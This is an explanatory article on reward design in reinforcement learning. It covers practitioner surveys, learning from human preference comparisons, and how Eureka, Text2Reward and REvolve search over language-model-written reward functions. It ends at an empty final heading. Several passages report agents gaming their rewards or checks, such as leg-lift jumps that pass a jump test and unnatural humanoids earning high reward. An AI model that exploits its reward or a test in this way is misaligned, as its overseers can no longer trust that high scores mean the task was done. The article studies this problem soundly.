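# Choosing reward functions by human preference, and how the labelling cost grows with the number of candidates

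## Reward functions, fitness metrics and what human comparisons replace

In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number after every action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The code that computes the number is the reward function, and even professionals often get it wrong. Language models can now write many reward functions at a time, but after an agent has been trained on each, the difficulty is finding out which agent behaves best. Sometimes a formula can settle that. When there is no formula, researchers have asked people to watch videos of the agents and pick the better ones, which takes more human time as the number of reward functions grows.

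For example, an agent might learn to drive a simulated car. Ten times a second, the simulator gives the agent a description of the situation (the state), which might include the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the car ahead. The agent outputs an action, which sets the steering and the accelerator or brake. The simulator computes what happens next, and the reward function turns the result into a number. It might give 1 point for each metre of progress towards the destination and subtract 100 for a collision. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and is now usually a neural network. Training consists of letting the agent drive and repeatedly adjusting the network so that actions that led to more points become more likely. A rollout is a recording of the policy at work, either as video or as a list of states and actions.

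What training maximises is the total over a whole drive. For a rollout τ with states s and actions a, the total under reward function R is

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)

and this is where the example goes wrong. On a 1,000-metre trip, a car that crashes halfway collects 500 − 100 = 400 points. A car that never leaves its parking space collects 0. By this reward function the crash is the better drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tried this same pair of drives on published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine came with enough detail to estimate the totals, and seven of the nine put the crash above the parked car.

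Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the crash's total to −500, below the parked car's 0. But a policy that arrives on one trip in three and crashes on the other two averages 0, so a policy that crashes slightly less often still beats staying parked. Knox and colleagues compared break-even points of this sort with accident statistics. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is not the relevant standard.

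### Reward design as a search

The formal statement of the problem goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). It has four parts. M is the world: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rules by which one state leads to the next. For the car, M is the simulator. 𝓡 is the set of all reward functions one could write for that world. A is the training procedure, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy, A(R). F is the fitness, which takes a finished policy and returns a number for how well it does the task. The goal is to find

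R* = the R in 𝓡 for which F(A(R)) is highest

or in words, the reward function whose trained policy turns out best. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, write F as a score for a single rollout and take the average over many, since a policy does not drive the same way every time. A reward function together with the policy trained on it is a candidate in the search.

F scores the policy that training produces, not the code of R, so scoring a single candidate requires a whole training run and the result depends on A. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world, then repeated the exercise after changing one setting of the learning algorithm, the weight it gives to later rewards. Each time, they ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did. The correlation between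 the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best reward function under one training procedure may therefore rank much lower under another.

Reward functions and fitness metrics are easy to confuse, since both score behaviour with a number. The reward is given at every step and is used for training, so it has to distinguish a bad drive from a slightly less bad one, even when the car cannot yet steer. A fitness metric measures how well the finished policy does the task. It is only needed at the end, so it can be coarse. For example, a score of 1 for reaching the destination without a collision, and 0 otherwise, is a sensible way to evaluate a trained car. It would be close to useless as a reward function, because an untrained car almost never arrives and so nearly every attempt scores 0.

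The grid world that Booth and colleagues adapted from Singh, Lewis and Barto shows how a good reward function can differ from the fitness metric. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The metric counts the time steps on which the agent is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. Yet the best reward function that Singh, Lewis and Barto found, for a version of the task without a time limit, gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it is only hungry. A hungry agent is therefore penalised less after drinking, which is a step towards eating.

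### How practitioners choose

In practice, people search for reward functions by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error, which meant writing a reward function, training an agent, looking at the result and changing the code. Asked how they judged the result, with several answers allowed, 18 said they watched the agent after training and 12 said they watched it during training. Fifteen plotted some performance metric, and only 2 scored example rollouts. Watching the agent was therefore the most common method, and for at least some of these people it was the only check besides the reward itself.

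Most of the 24 respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour, and four reported none. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole in the reward function, and 13 had changed the reward function because performance levelled off too low. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the survey for the claim that 89% of respondents found their reward functions sub-optimal, but the share cannot be above 83%, because four people answered no. The 89% probably comes from counting ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 boxes ticked on that question were some form of yes. The sample is small and the respondents were volunteers, but the result agrees with what research teams told Knox and colleagues about their driving rewards. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the rewards by trial and error.

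In a second study in the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour with the food-and-water task. Participants were told the goal, to eat as much as possible, and saw the true metric plotted as each agent trained. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the best policy under it was not a best policy under the metric. The usual mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed and forget that the agent's rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasonably judging this better than being both, but the best policy under that reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

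### Whether a metric is any easier to write

If the fitness metric F were always available, a program could run the search without anyone watching. Eureka, a reward search that depends on such a metric, works this way. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone able to write a good fitness metric could arguably have written a good reward function just as easily. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a study of agents for a racing video game, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) make the milder claim that designing the metric is "not necessarily simpler" than designing the reward.

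The stronger version seems wrong as a general claim. The participants in the food-and-water study had a perfect one-line metric, and half of them still could not write a reward function to match it. The metric is easier to write because it only has to rank finished policies correctly, whereas a reward function has to guide an agent that has just started learning, and its terms have to be balanced so that learning goes well.

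A fitness metric can be a simple check. For a robot arm that must open a cabinet, the metric that Ma and colleagues used with Eureka is 1 if the variable for the cabinet's position exceeds 0.39, and 0 otherwise. A robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation succeeds when the remaining angle falls below 0.1. A reward function that Eureka wrote for such a hand is more complicated. It adds a term for the remaining angle to a term for the distance between fingertips and object, then subtracts a penalty for spinning too fast. Each of these needs a weight, as well as constants that set how sharply it falls off. A check can be too simple, though. The one for pouring water from a kettle into a bucket tests only whether the spout is near the bucket.

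Good driving is harder to measure. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a metric would have to cover, including progress, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car. Someone would then have to weigh these against each other, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would not all choose the same weights. The official statistics leave out most of these attributes. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive per disengagement, meaning each time a safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. This covers only two of the eight, distance and a count of bad events. It also gives safety drivers a reason to wait too long, since taking over early prevents collisions but makes the figure worse. Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone who could write the metric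 would have done most of the work of writing the reward, and this holds for driving.

Changing one condition of a task can make its fitness metric inadequate. Ma and colleagues, in the Gran Turismo study, point out that early racing agents drove alone on the track, where the aim was a low lap time. When the agent must race other cars and win "while maintaining good sportsmanship", lap time is no longer enough to judge its performance.

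In a third kind of case, a metric exists but doesn't measure what people want. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked for a simulated humanoid that jumps "like a real human". It is easy to check whether the humanoid leaves the ground. But the most common behaviour they saw was what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg to bring its weight up, pushes off with the other, then lowers the first leg to stay in the air longer. This passes the check but clearly doesn't look like a person jumping.

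Whether a task needs human comparisons depends on whether success shows up in a few variables that the simulator already records, as it does for a door task. In driving in traffic and human-like movement, success depends mostly on how the agent behaves, which people can recognise without being able to write it down. Sometimes people cannot judge success either. Yu and colleagues left a four-legged robot that follows speed commands out of their human trials because viewers could not tell from video whether it was obeying. The metric for that task is the size of the error in the robot's speed and turning.

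### Two uses of human comparisons

When no metric is available, one can ask people which of two rollouts is better, rather than asking them to score each video, say out of ten. Knox and colleagues note that people find it difficult to score drives consistently, but that saying which of two drives is better is sometimes easy. These comparisons can be used in two quite different ways.

The older use is to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer and then serves as the reward function itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, or said the two were equal or that they could not tell. The network learned to give each moment of a clip a reward such that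 the totals explained the choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the predicted totals for the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strengths from comparisons. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is one half when the two totals are equal, and it approaches 1 as the first clip's total increases relative to the second's. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's current predictions, new clips were taken from its behaviour, and people's answers were used to correct the network.

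People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

In that work, simulated robot tasks took 700 comparisons, and the agents came close to those trained on the true reward. Atari video games took 5,500, with mixed results. For behaviours that had no reward function, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, a two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from 800, and a car in the game Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. Hired workers took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison, so the tasks they labelled needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Yu and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which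 learning to press a button took more than 10,000 comparisons. The method's largest success has been in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the technique behind the release of ChatGPT and now one part of a longer training process, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check.

The newer use leaves out the reward model. A language model writes several reward functions as ordinary code, each one is used to train a separate policy, and people compare the finished policies. Their choices decide which reward functions are kept for the next round and used as the basis for new ones. Hazra and colleagues describe these people as the fitness function, the role F had in the formal problem. Yu and colleagues restate that problem with a set of preferences in place of F. A policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to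 produce the preferred rollout than the other one, and the goal is to find the reward function whose policy best satisfies the preferences.

One advantage of searching over reward functions is that the result is code a person can read, which Hazra and colleagues count in its favour where safety matters. A reward model is a network that comes without such an explanation. It also needs enough comparisons to determine a reward for every situation the agent may meet, so the number rises with the difficulty of the task, though a single training run supplies the clips. In a search over finished candidates, a person judges only the candidates that exist, which may be a few dozen, but each one needs a full training run before anyone can watch it and adds to the comparisons. Ma and colleagues, in the Gran Turismo study, think the human effort largely defeats the purpose of automating the search, because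 it grows with the number of reward functions the program writes.

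## Eureka: a reward search that depends on a fitness metric

Ma and colleagues released Eureka in October 2023 to automate the trial and error that most practitioners use to design rewards. A language model writes the reward code, and a fitness metric replaces a person watching the agent. Researchers still compare newer methods with Eureka. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which introduces a different kind of reward search, uses it as one of five baselines.

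### One round of the search

The user supplies a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", the simulator's source code, and a fitness metric. A script cuts the source code down to the part that computes what the agent observes, which is enough to show the language model which variables it can use, such as the torso's position and velocity. The prompt, which is the same for every task, asks for Python code that returns the total reward and the value of each component, for instance one number for speed and another for posture.

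1. The language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some have bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. Eureka trains a separate policy on each reward function that runs.
3. It scores every policy with the metric. In the notation of the formal problem, it computes F(A(R₁)), …, F(A(R₁₆)) and keeps the R with the largest value.
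4. It writes a feedback text about the winner, listing how each component of the reward, and the metric itself, changed during training.
5. The language model receives the winner's code with this text and writes 16 revised versions, which start the next round.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the reward function with the highest score from any round. Each round tries up to 16 reward functions, so one search tries up to 80. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, trying up to 400 reward functions, and reported the best result. One search took less than a day on eight data-centre GPUs, and nobody had to watch any of the policies.

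One Eureka log, for the running humanoid, shows how GPT-4 revises a reward function. The winner of the second round was the sum of a speed term and a torso-height term. According to the feedback text, the speed term had climbed from about 1 to 204 during training, while the height term had stayed near 3.3. The prompt includes general advice to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for using energy, and the humanoid's score on the metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

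The candidates in a single round can differ widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements 14 reward-search methods in one program, describes a round of Eureka with eight candidate reward functions for a robot arm that has to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

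### Results against expert-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as balancing a pole or making a four-legged robot run, and 20 involved a pair of robot hands. The researchers who designed each task had also written a reward function for it. Eureka's reward functions did at least as well as these on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, or 83% of the total. Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, so that figure seems to include ties.

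The average margin was 52%. To compare tasks with different metrics, Ma and colleagues used the score

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

where Human is the result of training on the expert's reward function and Sparse is the result of training directly on the fitness metric. A score of 1 means that Eureka matched the expert. Before averaging, they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because a few were extreme (one Eureka reward function for opening a cabinet scored 11.98). The size of the average therefore depends partly on where they put the limit.

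The training settings came with the benchmarks and suited the expert rewards, but Eureka had a larger advantage because it chose its winner from up to 400 candidates using the same metric that then decided the comparison. The results are good evidence that the search can raise a metric it has been given, but they provide little evidence about whether the policies are better in any other respect.

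The best-known result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, also relied on a numerical check. Eureka first found a reward function for turning the pen to random orientations. Ma and colleagues then continued training the same policy on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The simulator moved to the next orientation whenever the pen came close enough to the current one.

Writing many candidates and revising the winner both contributed to these results. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 reward functions at once, with no feedback, the best one did worse than the best from two rounds of 16.

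These results all came from experiments with a language model from early 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods using a current model and nearly equal training budgets for most of them. An automated version of REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method, including Eureka, was consistently better than the rest.

### Where the metric enters

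Eureka uses the fitness metric for every selection. The metric determines which of the 16 candidates the language model revises, which round's winner the search returns, and which of the five repeated searches counts as the result. It also appears in the feedback text. In the humanoid's log, ten values of the metric, rising from −0.05 to 3.67, are listed under the values for speed and height. The prompt's first piece of advice, to rewrite the whole reward function if the success rate is always near zero, also depends on these values.

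Without a fitness metric, Eureka would have no way to pick which candidate to revise or which to return at the end. A language model could still write 16 reward functions, a computer could still train 16 policies, and the component values would still be available for the feedback.

Eureka cannot choose the best candidate by comparing how many points each one's policy collects, because every candidate reward function has its own scale. In the humanoid's second round, the speed term was the exponential of the speed. In the third, GPT-4 divided the speed by five before taking the exponential, so a speed that earned 204 points under the old formula earns about 3 under the new one. Choosing by points would almost certainly have kept the older reward function, although its policy was slower.

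It is less clear how much the metric matters in the feedback text. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from the feedback and left only the metric, the average score on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%. They did not report the opposite test, with the component values but no metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closer to this test. It measures the effect of 30 design choices on nine tasks, adding each choice to whichever of three existing methods it applied to. Including the score in the feedback had no clear benefit. Neither did including the component values, which is hard to reconcile with the 28.6% drop. Using task success to rank the candidates was one of only four choices that clearly helped. The metric is therefore probably most useful for selecting candidates, and people would have to take over that role.

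*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka automates the refinement of reward functions but "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is". Ma and colleagues list the need for a metric among Eureka's limitations and give running "in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to put into a formula. For such cases, they tried using people instead of a metric.

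### Eureka's trial of human input

Ma and colleagues tried two kinds of human input, one of which was existing code. On several of the hand tasks, they replaced the first round's output with the expert's reward function and let Eureka improve it. This did better than both the expert's reward function and ordinary Eureka on every task they selected. For pouring water from a kettle, a single round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. For throwing an object from one hand to the other, the rate rose from 33% to 64%. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. Existing code is a useful starting point for a search, but Eureka still used the fitness metric to select every winner, so this approach doesn't help with tasks that lack a metric.

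The other kind of input was written comments, which the researchers used without the fitness metric, again on the running humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comment on the resulting behaviour replaced the automatic feedback. The process took four comments, which the researchers wrote themselves in colloquial language so as not to rely on expertise.

- The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, and the remark asked for running.
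- The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck, and the remark asked for upright running.
- The third hopped on one foot, and the remark asked again for upright running.
- After the fourth, the remark pointed out that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and asked for it back.

The last remark is about a penalty that had disappeared from the code, so whoever wrote it had read the reward function as well as watched the humanoid. A low torso would have been visible from the video alone.

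Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the policy that came out of the four remarks and one of the best policy from the ordinary search. The first version of the paper reports that 15 students preferred the policy trained with human remarks and 5 preferred the other. If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. The preferred humanoid was also about a quarter slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 against 7.53, so selecting by Eureka's metric would have favoured the policy that most of the students liked less.

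Later work suggests that this was not specific to one humanoid. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated how natural policies looked. On a humanoid benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place could earn similar rewards.

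The vote is good evidence that a metric can favour the wrong policy, but weak evidence that people could replace the metric, because nobody chose between candidates during the trial. Each round had only one candidate, which automatically became the basis for the next round. The 20 students voted after the search had ended, and they all judged the same pair of videos. In an ordinary Eureka search, someone would have to pick the best of 16 policies in each of five rounds, including rounds in which most of the humanoids fall over or move in similar ways.

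The trial also had no control. The ordinary search aimed for speed alone, while the remarks specified upright running. Ma and colleagues did not test a search whose task description specified upright running from the start. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better description of the task, which a person could have written without watching anything.

### Text2Reward: one candidate and one comment per round

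*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar use of written comments a month before Eureka came out. A language model receives an instruction and a compact description of the robot and the objects around it, written as Python classes, and writes a single reward function. The system runs the code and returns any error messages to the model until the code works, which cut the share of faulty code from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watches a video of the policy and types a comment, and the model writes a new version of the reward function.

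Even without comments, the reward functions roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 tasks with robot arms. Six other behaviours, such as a one-legged robot doing a backflip, had no expert reward for comparison, so Xie and colleagues watched 100 recordings of each and judged between 94% and 100% to be successes. People in their study therefore spent most of their viewing on scoring finished policies rather than guiding the search.

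They tested the comments on two tasks. When they asked a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it ended up with its torso the wrong way up. The instruction had not specified which way up the robot should be, and one comment fixed the problem. The harder task was to stack one cube on another. The researchers acted as an ordinary user who could see the video and the learning curve but not the code. When the language model had seen an expert's reward function for a related task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without this example, its first reward functions were worse and the comments helped less.

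That difference shows the weakness of working on one candidate at a time. A comment can repair a reward function that is nearly right, but if the first draft is poor, the person has no other candidate to switch to and has to improve it or start again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists Text2Reward as having no ranking and no selection. The method takes little human time only because it produces so few candidates. Each search on the cube task produced three reward functions and needed two comments. At that rate, the 400 candidates that Eureka tries would need hundreds of comments.

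### Breadth of search against human work

A simple calculation shows what a wider search gains. Suppose that one reward function in ten is good. A single draft is then good 10% of the time, while a batch of 16 contains at least one good draft with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

Generating a batch helps only if someone or something can find the good candidate in it. Picking at random brings the chance of getting a good one back to 10%. Finding it takes almost no effort with a metric, but without one, people have to watch 16 policies per round, or 80 in a five-round search. Hazra and colleagues also object that keeping only the winner throws away useful candidates, but keeping several means that people must also judge how good the others are.

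Generating candidates one after another doesn't remove the need to compare them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares ways of dividing 16 Eureka candidates into rounds, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, the division made little difference. On the other three, the single round did worst, so smaller rounds with more feedback were if anything better. But every arrangement used the fitness metric to pick the best of the 16 candidates. A person who commented on one policy at a time would still need to determine which of the 16 was best, and would have to wait for each training run to finish before the next could start.

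The amount of human work depends mainly on the total number of candidates, however the search arranges them. Text2Reward keeps this work small by trying very few candidates, but risks getting stuck with a poor first draft. Eureka can try hundreds because it scores them with a formula.

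## REvolve: rating reward functions from choices between videos

REvolve searches about as widely as Eureka, but people do the scoring. Hazra and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. One search trains 112 policies. People watch videos of the policies two at a time and pick the better one, and a rating system from chess turns their choices into a score for each reward function.

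### One round of the search

REvolve is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions and makes new ones by altering and combining old ones. The solutions are reward functions in Python, and GPT-4 alters and combines them. In the first round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from a description of the task and a list of the variables it may use. The program trains a policy on each, people rate the policies, and the program assigns the reward functions at random to 13 sub-populations. Each later round has four steps.

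1. The program chooses parents for 16 new reward functions. For each one it picks a sub-population, favouring those with higher average ratings, and then picks parents inside it, again favouring higher ratings.
2. GPT-4 writes the new code. Half the time, on average, it receives one parent and changes a single component, which is a mutation. Otherwise it receives two parents and combines their best components, which is a crossover.
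3. The program trains a policy on each new reward function, and people compare videos of the policies in pairs. The videos last 30 to 40 seconds, and ties are allowed.
4. The program updates the ratings and decides which of the new reward functions to keep.

After seven rounds, counting the first, the search returns the reward function with the highest rating.

Hazra and colleagues give an example of a crossover for driving. One parent subtracted 1 for a collision and the other subtracted 100. The child took its speed and distance terms from the first parent and the penalty of 100 from the second. The code then limits the total reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so the larger penalty does not have a hundred times the effect. Reading the code is enough to see that the larger penalty makes every crash score −1, whereas under the smaller one a car could offset part of the penalty by crashing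 at a good speed.

A new reward function stays if its rating is at least the average of its sub-population. Suppose a sub-population has two members rated 1490 and 1530, for an average of 1510. The program would keep a newcomer rated 1516, which would raise the average to 1512, but drop one rated 1505, even though it's rated above one of the existing members. Hazra and colleagues chose the average over the maximum to keep the population varied. Separate sub-populations also help keep it varied, since a successful style of reward function cannot immediately spread to all 13. The program occasionally moves members between them.

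This search wastes fewer candidates than Eureka's, but it still has to train a policy for every below-average newcomer, and people still have to judge that policy. Hazra and colleagues therefore overstate the saving when they write that the search uses no resources on candidates it discards.

While comparing videos, the evaluators also tick boxes to say which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which need improvement. The program turns the ticks into text, which it adds to GPT-4's prompt when it picks the reward function behind that behaviour as a parent. The evaluators' choices between videos therefore determine which reward functions survive and reproduce, and GPT-4 uses their feedback to decide what to change.

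### How a choice changes a rating

The rating system is Elo, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every candidate starts at 1500. When people compare candidates with ratings a and b, the program first computes the score it expects the first one to get:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

This is 0.5 for equal ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The program then compares E with the actual score S, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

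new a = a + K × (S − E), with K = 32

The second candidate's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Two new candidates both start at 1500, so E is 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1516, while the loser drops to 1484. If the winner then meets another newcomer at 1500, its E is 0.523. A win is now slightly less surprising, so it earns 32 × 0.477, or about 15.3 points, while a loss would lower its rating by about 16.7.

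The formula for E is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Christiano and colleagues point out the same link between Elo and the model they used to learn rewards from choices. They fitted their reward model to all the collected comparisons together, whereas Elo processes comparisons one at a time, so the order slightly affects the ratings. If two new candidates each beat the other once, the one that won second finishes about 3 points ahead.

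Luck affects the ratings more than order does. If every video in a round comes from that round's 16 candidates, 200 comparisons give each candidate 25 appearances on average. Even if all 16 were equally good and every choice were a coin flip, a candidate would typically end up about 50 points above or below 1500. The rule for keeping candidates can tolerate errors of this size, because a lucky reward function only becomes one of several possible parents. Picking a single winner at the end is riskier, because the highest rating among dozens of candidates is probably due in part to luck.

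### Comparing candidates from different rounds

A rating is more complicated than a count of wins, but it corrects for candidates that win often because they met weak opponents. It also allows comparisons between candidates that have never met. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's rating will be above C's even if no one has watched A and C together. A search that keeps reward functions from several rounds needs these comparisons to determine whether a new one is better than those it already has.

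Ratings from different rounds are comparable only if people compare some videos across rounds. In each comparison, one candidate's rating rises by as much as the other's falls. If people only compared videos from the same round, the average rating would therefore be 1500 in every round, however much the driving improved. A candidate rated 1540 in the first round could then produce much worse driving than one rated 1480 in the seventh.

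Hazra and colleagues keep each candidate's rating from one round to the next and continue to update it. If a new candidate rated 1500 beats an older one rated 1560, it gains 18.7 points, rather than the 16 it would gain against an equally rated opponent, and the older candidate loses the same number. If the new policies are better, they gain points from the old ones, and the ratings reflect the improvement. Continued updating also weakens Hazra and colleagues' guarantee that the average rating of a sub-population can only rise. Admitting a member rated at or above the average cannot lower that average, but it can still fall when existing members lose later comparisons.

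The same limit applies to separate searches. Hazra and colleagues warn in a footnote that ratings from different methods are comparable only if people have compared the policies directly. Without such comparisons, a score of 1580 in a REvolve search can't be compared with a score of 1580 in a Eureka search, whereas two values of a fitness metric can be.

### The three tasks

In the main task, a car has to drive through a simulated city for 1,000 steps, using a camera image and sensor readings such as its speed. A collision ends the drive early. In the other two tasks, a humanoid has to run upright for 1,000 steps and a robot hand has to open a door within 400. GPT-4's training data might have included existing reward functions for these simulators, so Hazra and colleagues renamed the variables and left the simulators' names out of the prompts.

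REvolve ran each search with people and again without them. In the automatic version, a hand-written fitness metric replaces the ratings, and training statistics like Eureka's replace the evaluators' remarks. The paper also ran Eureka both ways, and in the human version people choose the winner and comment on it. Each task also had an expert-written reward function. The one for driving followed published practice, with weights tuned by exhaustive search. A person also drove the simulated car, using a driving simulator connected to the same environment.

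REvolve ran each search only twice, with different random seeds, because of the computing time. One round of the driving task used 16 data-centre GPUs for about 50 hours, so seven rounds took about two weeks. The other tasks took about a day per round.

### What people preferred

To compare the methods, Hazra and colleagues took the best policy from each and asked a new group of evaluators to choose between videos. None of these evaluators had taken part in the searches. The resulting Elo ratings were:

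| | Driving | Humanoid running | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve with people produced the highest-rated policy on every task, apart from the human driver. It leads the expert-written reward by 178 or 179 Elo points on each task, which means people should prefer its policy about 74% of the time. Its lead over Eureka with people is smaller, and the expected preference is about 60% for driving and door opening and 54% for the humanoid.

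The top and bottom of the table differ in whether people judged the candidates and in how the search used them, and both seem to matter about equally. Using people instead of a metric raised the rating in all six possible comparisons, by 80 points on average. Using REvolve's population instead of Eureka's single winner also raised it in all six, by 76 points on average. In driving, REvolve with a metric was rated higher than Eureka with people.

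The table doesn't show that REvolve drives as well as a person. The gap between them is only 11 points, but at K = 32 one more vote for REvolve would have reversed their order. Hazra and colleagues reported a 61-point gap in the first version of the paper, from June 2024, where the search ran for five rounds with one seed. The five entries common to both versions stayed in the same order, which is some reassurance about the ranking as a whole.

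A vote also favours policies that earlier voters selected, just as a test on Eureka's metric favours Eureka. Using new evaluators rules out that the winners merely suited particular people's tastes, but the searches with people still selected for something closer to the final test. A fairer test would use a measure that the human evaluators had not been selecting for, such as the hand-written metrics.

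### People against the metric, measured by the metric

The metric for driving combines collisions, speed and distance covered. For the humanoid it rewards a high average speed without falling, and for the hand it depends on how soon the door opens. The automatic searches used these formulas to choose candidates. In the searches with people, evaluators chose by watching videos. Hazra and colleagues report these best scores for REvolve:

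| | With people | With the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid running | 5.67 | 4.71 |
| Door opening | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The searches with people scored higher on every task, by 4% for driving, 20% for running and 27% for the door. This is surprising because the automatic searches optimised the same metric that the test used. If both methods chose from the same 16 policies, choosing by the metric could never give a lower score than people's choices. The searches with people must therefore have had better candidates to choose from.

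The evaluators' remarks are one likely reason. In the searches with people, GPT-4's prompt contained both the training statistics that the automatic version used and the text from the boxes the evaluators ticked, so GPT-4 had more information about what to fix. For example, a metric can show that a humanoid is slow, and an evaluator who sees that it also leans too far forward can tick a box about its posture.

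Hazra and colleagues give a similar explanation. The automatic feedback for the humanoid and the hand contains little besides speed or time to success, while the driving metric already covers several aspects of the behaviour. This fits the results, because people made the least difference in driving. But the explanation concerns the value of the feedback, and it doesn't show that choosing between videos selects candidates better than a metric does.

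People's choices between videos may have helped too. They might have favoured awkward but promising policies as parents, whereas selection by a metric would have favoured policies that scored well but could not improve much further. With only two seeds, some of the difference may also be chance. Separating the effect of the choices from that of the remarks would require one search in which people compare videos without leaving remarks, and another in which parents are selected by the metric and people only leave remarks. Hazra and colleagues ran neither, so the gain can only be attributed to the comparisons and remarks together.

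The result is still encouraging for tasks without a metric, because it shows that people can guide a whole search, including the early rounds, and end up with policies that also do well on a reasonable numerical check. Eureka's trial with written comments could not show this.

### Driving in new surroundings

Hazra and colleagues also tested whether the finished driving reward functions worked elsewhere, by using them to train new policies from scratch in two other simulated environments. The first had marked lanes, a different landscape and similar traffic. In a drive of up to 1,500 steps, the car trained on REvolve's reward function lasted 1,146 steps on average, against 759 for Eureka's and 710 for the expert's. The human driver completed all 1,500.

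The second environment had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring at once, and every trained car did badly. REvolve's car lasted 135 of 1,000 steps, Eureka's 99 and the expert's 71, while the human driver again reached the end. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the cause is the part of the policy that processes camera images, which sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. If they are right, a better reward function would not have solved the problem.

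These tests also show that the driving metric can be misleading. In heavy traffic the human driver scored 0.75 and REvolve's car 0.68, although the human finished the drive and the car typically failed before completing a seventh of it. Someone comparing videos of whole drives would see the difference immediately, but might miss it in a clip of 30 to 40 seconds that ended before the crash.

### The number of judgements

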